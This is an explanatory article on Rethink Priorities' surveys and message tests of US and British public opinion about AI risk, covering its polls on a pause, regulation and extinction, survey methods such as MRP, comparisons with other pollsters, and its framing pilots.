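# Rethink Priorities' surveys and message tests on AI risk

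## What Rethink Priorities does and how its surveys work

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a non-profit research organisation that Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded in 2018. Its staff study global health, animal welfare, whether AI systems could be conscious, and how donors should divide their money among such causes. Many of its readers and clients belong to the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to help others. Since April 2023, RP has also surveyed the public about the risks of AI, including human extinction.

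RP's Surveys and Data Analysis team runs the surveys. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, Greig and colleagues, 2025) describes the team as an on-demand research arm for organisations that cannot run their own audience research. A client might ask which programme to back or how to phrase an appeal. The team runs polls, experiments, expert surveys and focus groups, and often works for free for individuals and small organisations. Davis and colleagues put its 2025 spending at about $355,000.

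### The public studies

RP's published work on attitudes to AI risk fits in a short list.

- April 2023: Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, polled US adults on a pause in some AI research, on federal regulation and on the likelihood of extinction.
- June 2023: in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), the same two researchers polled US adults on the CAIS statement, a sentence from the non-profit Center for AI Safety which holds that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority.
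- August 2023 (date of publication): Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the reasons of those who disagreed.
- July to September 2024: 4,890 US adults answered the first wave of Pulse, RP's repeated survey on giving and on several causes. The AI results are in Rethink Priorities' *Pulse 2024* (2024).
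- July and August 2024: Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked people in Britain to name likely causes of extinction without a list to choose from.
- 2024: Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies on framing, the choice of words and emphasis with which to present an issue. AI risk was one of the causes.
- February to April 2025: about 5,600 US adults answered the second wave of Pulse, which Elsey and Moss reported in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (2025).

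RP planned a third wave of Pulse for later in 2025. It does not seem to have published one, or any other survey on AI risk, in 2026. Elsey's page on RP's website lists the second wave and nothing after it. The page also lists several studies of how people use language models, including a survey of 1,370 US adults in November 2024, but these are not about risk.

### Polls and survey experiments

Most of these studies are polls, which estimate what share of a population holds a view by asking every respondent the same question. Advocates usually want to know more than that. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each respondent a wording or message. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the wording or message.

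A poll might find that 60% of adults want AI regulated, but an advocate couldn't tell from that result whether mentioning extinction would raise or lower the figure. To find out, researchers have to mention extinction to a random half of a sample, leave it out for the other half, and compare the two groups' answers.

The April and June 2023 studies are polls. In June, Elsey and Moss asked a random half of the respondents whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and then whether they supported it. They asked the other half in the reverse order, to even out the effects of question order. Everyone read the same statement, so the randomisation doesn't show which message works better.

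For the August 2023 follow-up, Moss and Sleegers recruited 1,101 people and coded by theme the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed with the statement. They did not adjust the sample to match the population or vary any message, so the study is neither a poll in the strict sense nor an experiment. They name experimental message testing as a next step, such as comparing messages that mention extinction with messages that do not. People's stated reasons can suggest what to test, though Moss and Sleegers point out that these may be rationalisations after the fact.

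Two of the three framing pilots are randomized survey experiments. In one, about 1,400 US adults rated a set of causes. For each cause, they randomly saw either a moderate or a more controversial description, so roughly 700 people saw each version. In the other, Rethink Priorities randomly split about 2,100 US adults into three groups, which rated a term alone, a description without the term, or both together. In the British pilot, each of about 1,200 adults rated all seven ideas. Rethink Priorities' researchers explained in reply to a reader that this design gives more statistical precision for the money but invites people to compare the ideas. Someone who scores seven ideas in a row is partly ranking them, which people don't do when they read about an idea in a newspaper.

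Pulse is a poll, and its second wave included one small experiment. Elsey and Moss showed several statements about AI to 2,818 of the respondents. Half of these respondents saw a statement about AI ethics that played down more speculative harms by comparison, and the other half saw a version without the comparison.

RP has published a handful of tests on AI that randomise wording, and all of them measure how much people like or agree with a short text. None measures whether a message changes what someone believes about AI risk or leads them to do anything about it.

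Comparisons between pollsters and correlations between answers are easy to mistake for experimental evidence. Elsey and Moss found somewhat less support for a pause than the polling company YouGov had, and suggested that their more neutral wording may explain it. That may be right, but the two polls also sampled different people, and respondents weren't randomly assigned to one wording or the other. In the April poll, people who thought extinction more likely were also more likely to support a pause. But convincing more people of the danger would not necessarily raise support by that much, since something else, such as a general distrust of technology companies, could influence both answers.

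### The April 2023 poll, step by step

Elsey and Moss recruited their respondents on 14 April 2023 through Prolific, an online panel whose members take part in studies for pay. Prolific's members saw only the title "A survey about current attitudes", so people with a special interest in AI had no reason to pick it over another study. Respondents earned £0.75 for about five minutes. Any US resident over 18 could take part, and RP set no quotas for age, sex or anything else.

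RP placed two attention checks among the demographic questions, one near the start and one near the end, which people who were not reading would tend to fail. RP required respondents to pass both. Of 2,523 respondents, 2,444 (about 97%) consented, finished the survey and passed both checks.

Those 2,444 people were not a miniature of the country. To correct for this, Elsey and Moss used poststratification, the adjustment of survey estimates to the known make-up of the population. The arithmetic is simple when there are only two groups. Say that 80% of a sample is under 50 and 20% is over 50, and that 45% of the younger group and 65% of the older group support a policy. The raw result is

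$$0.8 \times 45\% + 0.2 \times 65\% = 49\%.$$

If the population is in fact split evenly between the two age groups, each group should count for half:

$$0.5 \times 45\% + 0.5 \times 65\% = 55\%.$$

Nobody has changed an answer, and a minority has become a majority.

The real groups are much finer. Elsey and Moss wanted to match the population on state, age, education, household income, sex, race and party at once. There are far more combinations of these characteristics than there were respondents, which leaves many combinations empty. They therefore began with a regression model, which estimates how each characteristic is related to the answer and then predicts the answer for every combination, including the empty ones. The model is "multilevel", meaning it pulls estimates for groups with few respondents, such as people from a small state, towards the pattern in the rest of the sample.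 It also uses each state's Republican vote share in 2020. The full procedure is called multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP.

Elsey and Moss used the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey for the population shares. They estimated party identification separately from Harvard University's 2020 Cooperative Election Study and added it to the census table. Every published percentage has its own 95% interval because no single margin of error applies to the whole poll under this method.

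Elsey and Moss note that researchers have used MRP to forecast elections from unrepresentative samples, which is a reason for some trust in the method. However, there is no equivalent of an election result to check estimates of opinions about extinction against.

### Probability of superiority

Many of RP's questions have answers on an ordered scale. For worry about AI, the steps are "Not at all", "Only a little bit", "A fair amount", "A lot" and "Nearly all the time". Averages of such answers are hard to interpret because nobody knows whether the steps are equally far apart. To compare two sets of answers, RP often uses the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from set A is higher than one from set B, with ties counting as half.

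$$PS = \frac{\text{pairs with } A > B \;+\; 0.5 \times \text{pairs with } A = B}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the five steps are numbered from 1 to 5, three made-up answers from June (1, 2 and 4) and three from April (1, 2 and 2) give nine pairs. The June answer is higher in four pairs, tied in three and lower in two. Each tie counts as half, so the probability of superiority is (4 + 1.5) / 9, or about 61%. A value of 50% means that neither set tends to be higher. When RP compared actual worry in June and April 2023, it got 52%, which Elsey and Moss treated as essentially no change.

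In the made-up example the figure is 61%, but June's answer is strictly higher in only four of the nine pairs, or 44%. The rest comes from ties, which count as half, as a footnote to the June 2023 report explains. In the second Pulse report, Elsey and Moss interpret values of 57% to 59% as the share of adults who would be expected to report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. The measure does not support that reading, because it compares different people drawn at random from the two surveys and so cannot show how many individuals became more worried. The percentage also includes half-counted ties.

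### What the adjustments cannot fix

Prolific is an opt-in panel whose members chose to join and then chose to take this survey. Poststratification can correct for having too few older people in the sample, but not for older respondents whose views differ from those of older people in general. Suppose, in the example above, that 65% of the over-50s on the panel support the policy but only 55% of all over-50s do. True support is then 50%, so adjusting the raw result from 49% to 55% made it less accurate. Elsey and Moss acknowledge the general problem and say that no method can correct for every bias of this sort.

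Some other AI surveys use panels recruited by random sampling. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of about 1,300 US adults each from such a panel. The panel used for Imagining the Digital Future's *Public opinion on being human in 2035 topline* (2025) also offers telephone interviews to people who do not use the internet. When one of these surveys and an RP poll produce similar results on a similar question, the opt-in problem matters less.

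Leaving out people who are offline probably has little effect on RP's national estimates. RP cites a 2021 Pew Research Center estimate that about 7% of US adults never use the internet. If they differed from everyone else by 30 percentage points on a question, including them would change the national figure by about two points. RP also asked its respondents how often they go online and added their answers to the weighting, which barely changed the estimates. Where infrequent users did differ, they tended to be more concerned about AI, so an overly online sample would, if anything, understate concern. This check covers people who rarely use the internet, but not those who never do, because an online poll can't reach them.

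Surveys can also produce pseudo-opinions, which are answers people make up on the spot because they were asked. In April 2023, few Americans could have had a settled view on a pause in AI research, because the open letter proposing it was only a few weeks old. Elsey and Moss acknowledge this problem, calling the topic complicated and probably new to most respondents. Weighting doesn't fix it, because it only estimates what answers the whole country would make up if asked.

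Open questions help somewhat. Respondents to the 2024 British survey had to name threats unprompted, so nobody could tick a risk they had never heard of. The question therefore measured salience, or how much an issue is on people's minds, more than agreement. Rethink Priorities declined a request to include the same question in Pulse because written answers take too much time and money in a survey of that size.

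### Funding and unpublished work

RP paid for both 2023 polls itself and published a methods statement with each, based on the American Association for Public Opinion Research's disclosure items. Donors on Manifund, a website for funding projects, gave money for the framing pilots, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy then added more.

RP has a stake in the results of its AI polls. It set up the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and it has given administrative support to AI safety groups such as Apollo Research and Truthful AI. These ties are not evidence that RP slants its questions. In the April poll, Elsey and Moss tried to avoid slanting them by giving respondents the views of technology leaders who opposed a pause as well as those who wanted one.

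The bigger gap in the record is RP's unpublished work. An older version of the team's web page, Rethink Priorities' *Surveys and Data Analysis*, described most of its output as "unpublished private commissions", and Davis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that this was still the case. The team offers message testing, and its report on the framing pilots mentions that earlier message tests found significant variation in how well different messages worked. Clients may therefore know much more about persuasion than the public studies show, and outsiders cannot tell whether the published results are typical of the rest.

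To their credit, Elsey and Moss disclosed that the June 2023 questionnaire contained three further questions about AI, which they withheld "for private analyses". They did not say what the questions were or whether these came before the published ones, where they could have influenced the answers.

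## Public support for a pause, regulation and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter that cited "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for a pause of at least six months on certain large-scale AI systems. On 3 April YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Of these adults, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it. Between 7 and 11 April YouGov tried three wordings of the question on a new sample and found 57–61% in support and 19–22% opposed.

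RP ran its own poll on 14 April, partly to test whether different wording would change such results. Elsey and Moss adapted YouGov's question about the pause. They also drew on the Monmouth University Poll (2023), a January telephone survey of 805 adults, for two questions, one about regulation and one about whether AI would do more good or harm.

| Question | RP, April 2023 | Other pollster |
|---|---|---|
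| Pause on some AI development | 51% for, 25% against | YouGov, April 2023: 57–61% for, 19–22% against |
| Federal agency for AI, like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 70% for, 21% against | Monmouth University Poll, January 2023: 55% for, 41% against |
| Overall effect of AI | 48% more good, 31% more harm | Monmouth University Poll, January 2023: 9% more good, 41% more harm |

Elsey and Moss quote YouGov's ranges as 58–61% and 19–23%, a trivial difference.

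### The pause

YouGov's original question mentioned the signatories and their fears but nobody who disagreed, so respondents could easily guess which answer the pollster expected. To reduce any shift in answers caused by such guesses, known as a demand effect, Elsey and Moss wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added a short account of what other technology leaders thought. They suggest that this more neutral wording may be why they found slightly less support.

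YouGov's second poll partly tests that idea, because it randomly assigned its 1,000 respondents to one of three wordings. Support for the pause was 61% with the original wording and 57% with one that left out the letter. The third wording added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, and 60% supported the pause. Adding the opposing view changed support by one point, whereas RP's result differs from YouGov's result with the original wording by ten points.

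This counts against RP's explanation, but the groups were small. With about 333 people per wording, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is at least seven points. Mentioning the opposing view could have lowered support by as much as eight points, or raised it by about six. YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here", which is a stronger claim than the data support. YouGov also did not test changing "more than 1,000" to "some".

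Factors other than wording moved the answers by nearly as much as the gap that needs explaining. Support fell from 69% to 61% between YouGov's two polls, though the wording was the same. The second poll sampled only citizens, who had already answered several questions about human extinction, and more time had passed since the letter.

The answer options differed too. RP offered a neutral answer, which it estimates 20% of adults would choose, while YouGov's respondents could only take a side or say they were unsure. Many people take a middle answer when they can, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). But among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause in RP's poll and 75% did in YouGov's balanced version. The neutral option can explain the gap only if it mostly attracted people who leaned towards a pause.

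RP's neutral wording may have lowered support for the pause by a few points, but the two polls differ in too many other ways to tell. In every version, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one. Elsey and Moss found more support than opposition in every demographic group they looked at, although men were about one and a half times as likely as women to be opposed. Political party made no clear difference.

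### An agency like the FDA

Monmouth and RP asked nearly identical questions about a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices, but RP found 15 points more support and 20 points less opposition. Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

Some opinions may have changed. OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two polls, and the pause letter came out about a week later. The difference may also come from the samples, since Monmouth telephoned a random sample and RP used an opt-in panel. In Monmouth's poll, 76% of adults under 35 favoured the agency, compared with just under half of those aged 35 and over. If the older members of RP's panel think more like young people than most others their age do, RP's estimate would be too high even after weighting.

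Elsey and Moss also cite a November 2022 poll by Harris and the research organisation MITRE, in which 82% of adults supported government regulation of AI. This figure may be higher than the other two partly because "regulation" in general is easier to agree with than a particular kind of agency. All three polls found a majority in favour, but campaigners have reason to be careful about quoting the 70% figure, since a random sample gave 55% on almost the same question.

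Democrats supported the agency more than Republicans did in both polls. Elsey and Moss were surprised that RP's respondents didn't split by party in the same way over the pause. They suggest that people may have pictured companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement.

### Good and harm

RP and Monmouth got opposite results on the overall effect of AI. Elsey and Moss call this their largest departure from earlier polls and say the cause isn't clear.

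Monmouth's wording is one possible explanation. Monmouth asked what would happen if computer scientists "really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", after earlier mentioning computers that could "think for themselves". Elsey and Moss suspect that this wording brings hostile machines to mind.

The different answer scales may also explain part of the gap between the two polls. Monmouth offered three answers: more good, more harm, or about equal amounts. RP offered more gradations, so someone who expected slightly more good than harm had a better option than "about equal". The middle answer was much less popular in RP's poll, at 19% against Monmouth's 46%. But the share expecting more good was 39 points higher in RP's poll, and the smaller middle group can account for at most 27 of those points. Most of the rest has to come from the "more harm" side, where RP's figure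 was 10 points lower.

Elsey and Moss also mention that Monmouth's poll was older and smaller, but neither fact explains much of the difference. Monmouth got almost the same answers in 2015, when 11% expected more good and 42% more harm, so a sudden swing within a few months would be odd. And a margin of error under six points is too small to explain a 39-point gap.

Evidence from other surveys counts against RP on the remaining issue, its panel. Roser compared five surveys from 2026 that all used random samples, and in every one more Americans were negative about AI than positive. Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. According to Roser, the concerned already outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021. These comparisons are imperfect because being concerned isn't the same as expecting more harm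 than good. Still, random samples leaned negative both before and after RP's poll, so its finding that 48% expected more good than harm is probably its least reliable headline figure.

### How likely is extinction?

In its second April poll, YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause the end of the human race, without setting a time limit. Seventeen percent thought it very likely and 27% somewhat likely. Elsey and Moss worried that some of these respondents were thinking of the very distant future, so they asked about fixed periods. They estimate that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50.

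They then asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Only 4% picked AI. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and climate change, asteroid impact and pandemics also finished ahead of AI. When YouGov let people rate nine causes separately, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI, which placed it fifth. Both results could easily be true of the same public, because the first question didn't record second choices. Someone who put AI just behind nuclear war counted the same as someone who thought the idea was absurd.

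People might also hide their real views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents what share of the public they thought would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the mean was 18%, compared with the 9% who gave that answer themselves. Elsey and Moss couldn't tell whether people were slightly reluctant to admit this view or overestimated how many others held it.

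Many prominent AI researchers and executives signed the CAIS statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 adults about the statement on 2 and 3 June 2023. It estimates that 59% of the public agreed with it, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When the question was about support rather than agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it. Disagreement was most common among people aged 18 to 24, though a majority of them agreed.

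Agreeing with the extinction statement does not commit anyone to a policy. Elsey and Moss point out that a person can also want AI regulated without thinking its risks are comparable to those of nuclear war.

This time they also asked for a number: the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero. Ten invented answers show how all of this can be true at once:

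$$0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 10,\ 20,\ 30,\ 50,\ 60,\ 87$$

The ten answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26%. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which is 15%, and the most common answer is 1%. Six of the ten people gave a figure below the mean, and four thought the risk was 1% or less. If the person who answered 87 had said 57 instead, the mean would drop to 23% and the median wouldn't change.

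A headline that "Americans see a 26% chance of extinction" would therefore reflect hardly anyone's view. A few high answers pull the mean up, and it isn't clear how to interpret those answers, since a respondent who writes 50% may believe the odds are even or may have no idea. Elsey and Moss warn that people may not grasp what their percentages imply, and recommend showing the whole distribution. Even the median is not especially low compared with the median of around 5–10% in a survey of AI researchers that they cite.

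### Worry from 2023 to 2025

People who tell YouGov they are "concerned" about extinction may think it is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel distressed by the thought. Naming a threat also seems to raise concern about it. YouGov found 43% at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, and then 46% concerned about AI ending it, even though AI is only one possible cause.

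Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. In April 2023 they estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all. General expectations of harm from AI predicted worry better than a belief in extinction did. They suggest that job loss is easier to imagine than human extinction, and that people may feel they can do more about it.

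RP asked about worry again in June 2023 and in both waves of Pulse, its larger repeated survey. The table's last column compares 2025 with each earlier survey using the probability of superiority, where .50 means no difference.

| Survey | Worry a little or not at all | Worry a fair amount | 2025 answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 72% | 21% | .59 |
| June 2023 | 68% | 24% | .57 |
| July–September 2024 | 60% | 27% | .51 |
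| February–April 2025 | 56% | 29% | – |

Worry clearly rose between 2023 and 2024 but hardly changed between 2024 and 2025 (.51, interval .50 to .52). Rethink Priorities wondered whether worry was levelling off as people got used to AI, but its published series ends in 2025, too early to show whether it was.

Even in 2025, most adults said they worried little about something that a majority had called a global priority two years earlier. These results don't necessarily conflict, because agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort and people can favour precautions against many things they rarely think about. Elsey and Moss also acknowledge that they had no figures for worry about other issues. If most people hardly worry about nuclear war from day to day either, low worry about AI is weak evidence that they don't take it seriously.

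### The polls of autumn 2026

Telephone polls come closest to continuing the 2023 extinction questions. In January 2023, 55% of Monmouth's respondents were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in late September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The wording differs, but the 18-point rise is hard to attribute to "concerned" being a slightly milder word than "worried". Comparing the 73% with RP's 2025 figures doesn't show that worry jumped, because Quinnipiac's question names the threat and asks about concern, while RP's worry question does neither.

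Support for slowing AI down is also broad. In a September survey of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That is well above the 55% and 70% who favoured an FDA-like agency in 2023, but Quinnipiac asked about "safety standards", which sounds milder and doesn't mention a federal agency.

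Support for a full stop depends on which alternatives a survey offers. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe. The institute had sponsored the 2023 letter, so it has an interest in the result. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Much of the support for a pause in yes-or-no questions, including those asked in 2023, may come from people who would choose a milder option if offered one.

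Party matters more now than it did in RP's pause question. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In April 2023, few voters could have known their party's position on a pause. President Trump may also be part of the reason for the change. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes him resisting a slowdown that even some leaders of AI companies were asking for.

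None of these polls repeats RP's question about daily worry. The nearest recent measure comes from Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), which found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year before. That fear is narrower and concerns technology in general, but the increase gives some reason to doubt that worry about AI levelled off in 2025. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that AI still wasn't a top priority for voters in October, when they put the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran first.

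## Tests of how AI risk is described

In a June 2023 poll, 59% of the public agreed with the CAIS statement and about a quarter disagreed, but the poll couldn't show why. For the follow-up published that August, Rethink Priorities recruited people from the Prolific panel who hadn't taken part in its earlier AI surveys. It asked them whether they agreed with the statement, then asked them to briefly explain their answer.

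### Why people disagreed

Lance Bush sorted the 342 disagreeing answers into themes, and Moss then reviewed this work and coded the answers again. An answer could count under several themes, and the coders went by what people wrote rather than what it might imply. For example, an answer saying that AI was nothing to worry about would not count as denying extinction, because it doesn't mention extinction. RP doesn't report how often the two coders agreed, so it is hard to tell how much the percentages depend on their judgement.

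| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

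These are shares of the people who disagreed. The 123 who put other priorities first were only about 11% of everyone RP recruited.

Many of them objected to the statement's comparison, which places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one person wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among disagreeing respondents younger than the median age of 30, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. RP thinks climate change may explain the difference, but it found the pattern while exploring the data and recommends checking it in a larger sample.

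The most common combination of reasons, given by about 8% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more and that AI was not a threat yet. Several people judged the danger by the AI they knew. One had trouble getting Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages, and another remembered writing a paper on the dangers of AI in 1984. RP was struck by how many people treated AI's present limits as enough reason not to worry now, without adding that AI would stay limited or that there would be time to react. These answers are from 2023, and the "not yet" objection in particular may be less common now that AI is far more capable.

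### From objections to advice

Rethink Priorities drew several tentative lessons for people who write about AI risk. Comparisons with nuclear war might provoke a backlash, either because people care a great deal about nuclear war or because they don't find the comparison credible. Writers may need to argue for urgency, which they could do by explaining why preparations have to start early, without claiming that dangerous AI is close. The word "extinction" may make a message less plausible, since some of the people who rejected extinction as a risk were worried about other harms, such as governments using AI against their own citizens. Some objections rest on misunderstandings that writers could try to correct, like the belief that AI can only do what someone has programmed it to do.

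These hypotheses are sensible but untested. Everyone read the same sentence, so nobody knows how those 342 respondents would have answered without the reference to nuclear war. RP points out that people may also have several reasons for a view, each sufficient on its own. Someone persuaded that AI was as urgent as climate change might still disagree on other grounds.

RP didn't formally analyse people's reasons for agreeing, which also matter because the comparison that annoyed some people may have persuaded others. Suppose that dropping nuclear war from the statement won over 30 of the 123 people who had other priorities, but lost 50 who had agreed because the comparison made the danger sound serious. The shorter statement would address the most common objection and still be less popular. RP mentions that the comparison also stops people from thinking the statement is about something milder,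 such as job losses.

In a comment on Rethink Priorities' first Pulse results, Moss later wrote that people's reasons for agreeing included warnings from technology experts, the *Terminator* films, and AI that seemed to learn faster than anyone could handle. So films made some people take the danger seriously and gave others a reason to dismiss it. It would be hard to guess from written answers alone whether mentioning science fiction helps or hurts.

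### A moderate and a controversial description

In November 2024, Rethink Priorities posted three pilot studies under the title *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*. "EA" stands for effective altruism, and longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The first pilot comes closest to testing the 2023 advice about extinction.

About 1,400 US adults read short descriptions of eight causes, without their names. For AI risk, a random half saw what RP called the moderate version: "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The other half saw the controversial version, which described work to prevent "possible threats from advanced artificial intelligence" that could "threaten the extinction of humanity". Respondents then rated on a seven-point scale how much they liked or disliked "a movement that promotes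 giving resources to this area".

Controversial versions were generally less popular, but the gap varied a lot between causes. According to RP, the gap was large for factory farming and digital sentience (the possible consciousness of AI systems), while for climate change and pandemic preparedness the two versions were about equally popular. RP gives the AI risk results only in charts. Its text doesn't include AI risk in either group, which suggests a gap somewhere in between.

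A small gap would also be hard to tell from chance. If ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is a guess, the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 700 would be

$$1.96 \times 1.5 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{700} + \tfrac{1}{700}} \approx 0.16 \text{ points},$$

and weighting the answers to match the population would make it somewhat larger. RP itself warns that samples of this size can only reliably detect fairly large differences.

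### Why the gap doesn't isolate "extinction"

Even a precise figure for AI risk wouldn't isolate the effect of the word "extinction", because the two descriptions differ in several ways. The moderate one includes a goal that sounds good, safety, and two familiar ways to reach it, while the controversial one lists threats without any measures to address them. Respondents who preferred the moderate version may have disliked talk of extinction, or they may have liked regulation.

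To separate these explanations, researchers would need four descriptions:

| | Leaves out extinction | Mentions extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Names research and regulation | RP's moderate version | Missing |
| Names no method | Missing | RP's controversial version |

If the moderate version scored 0.3 points higher, the difference could come entirely from naming research and regulation raising the score, or entirely from mentioning extinction lowering it. RP's two versions would give the same result either way. Testing all four combinations of methods and extinction wording would let researchers compare descriptions that differ only in whether they mention extinction.

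The pandemic result gives some reason to doubt that the mention of extinction alone made the controversial AI description less popular. RP's controversial description of pandemic preparedness ended with illnesses that "could threaten the destruction of humanity", almost the same ending as in the AI version, and people liked it about as much as the moderate one. So mentioning the end of humanity doesn't make every cause less popular, though pandemics may be a special case because people may not find such warnings alarmist after Covid-19. RP suggests this explanation itself, and adds that it may just have picked descriptions that were too similar.

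RP later used a cleaner method to test taglines for a website about effective altruism. *Framing EA* (Moss 2025) describes a survey in which 1,453 US adults rated possible taglines. Those containing "doing good better" did worse than the rest, but they also differed in other ways. RP therefore ran a second survey, of 1,006 adults, using two pairs of taglines that differed only in whether they said "do good better" or "do the most good". The second phrase did considerably better in both pairs, so the wording is a reasonable explanation for the difference. RP has not published a similar follow-up on AI and extinction, though its report on the pilots named references to extinction as something to test next.

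### Liking a movement and backing a policy

The first pilot measured how much people like a movement, which differs from what most AI campaigners want to know. Someone may want strict rules for AI companies without being interested in a movement that raises money for AI safety, and someone who admires such a movement may distrust regulators.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of question matters. In its 2024 *Pulse* survey, Rethink Priorities asked a random 40% of respondents how important various causes were, and the other 60% whether they supported charitable donations to them. For most causes, higher importance ratings went with more support for donations. Nuclear weapons were an exception, with much less support for donations than their importance rating would suggest. Rethink Priorities thinks people may see the danger as serious but doubt that donations can do much about it. Some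 people could feel the same about AI, and so might strongly support a law but have little enthusiasm for a movement.

The two surveys also found slightly different party divides. In the framing pilot, every cause appealed most to Democrats and least to Republicans. In the 2024 Pulse survey, supporters of the two parties rated AI risk about equally important but were far apart on climate change. Rethink Priorities took this as a sign that safety rules could win support from both parties, although importance ratings are weak evidence of which rules people would accept.

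### AI safety next to other causes

The other two pilots tested names and broader ideas. In the second, Rethink Priorities gave US adults terms such as "existential security" and "global catastrophic risk reduction", with or without a description. AI was not a separate item, but several descriptions mentioned "dangerous technological developments". Most terms were less popular without a description, mainly because more people answered neutrally. RP suggests the terms may have been unclear. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did relatively well even alone, while "existential security" did rather badly and "longtermism" was particularly unpopular.

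In the third pilot, about 1,200 UK adults rated seven ideas by name and description, again from 1 to 7. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving (using evidence to decide where to donate) 5.65, and longtermism 4.75. AI safety's probability of superiority was 78% against longtermism but only 51% against global catastrophic risk reduction. AI safety was also among the topics people most wanted to learn about. Pandemic preparedness was about as well liked, but fewer people wanted to hear more about it, perhaps because they felt they already knew enough.

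RP suggests that promoting AI safety directly, or as part of reducing catastrophic risks, might be better than promoting it through longtermism. This seems right, since longtermism did poorly in both countries and the 1.25-point gap with AI safety is large on a seven-point scale. It is less clear why longtermism did poorly. RP described it abstractly in the American pilot, referring to a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", so a more concrete description might have done better.

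Everyone rated all seven ideas, so comparison with longtermism may have raised AI safety's score of 6.00. Showing each person only one idea would give a better estimate of how many people would be drawn to AI safety on its own. The British pilot also tested only one description of AI safety, so it can't show whether another would have scored higher or lower.

### What forecasters expected

Results like these can seem obvious in hindsight, so Rethink Priorities checked whether people could have predicted them. It set up six questions on Manifold, a website where users bet on future events, and the bettors favoured the right answer on two of them.

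| Question | Favoured answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK: effective giving or AI safety better liked? | Effective giving (72%) | AI safety |
| UK: effective altruism or global catastrophic risk reduction better liked? | Effective altruism (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| UK: more interest in AI safety or pandemic preparedness? | Pandemic preparedness (67%) | AI safety |
| UK: effective giving or pandemic preparedness better liked? | Effective giving (62%) | Pandemic preparedness |
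| US: "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" better liked? | Global catastrophic risk reduction (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| US: "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction" better liked? | Existential risk reduction (70%) | Existential risk reduction |

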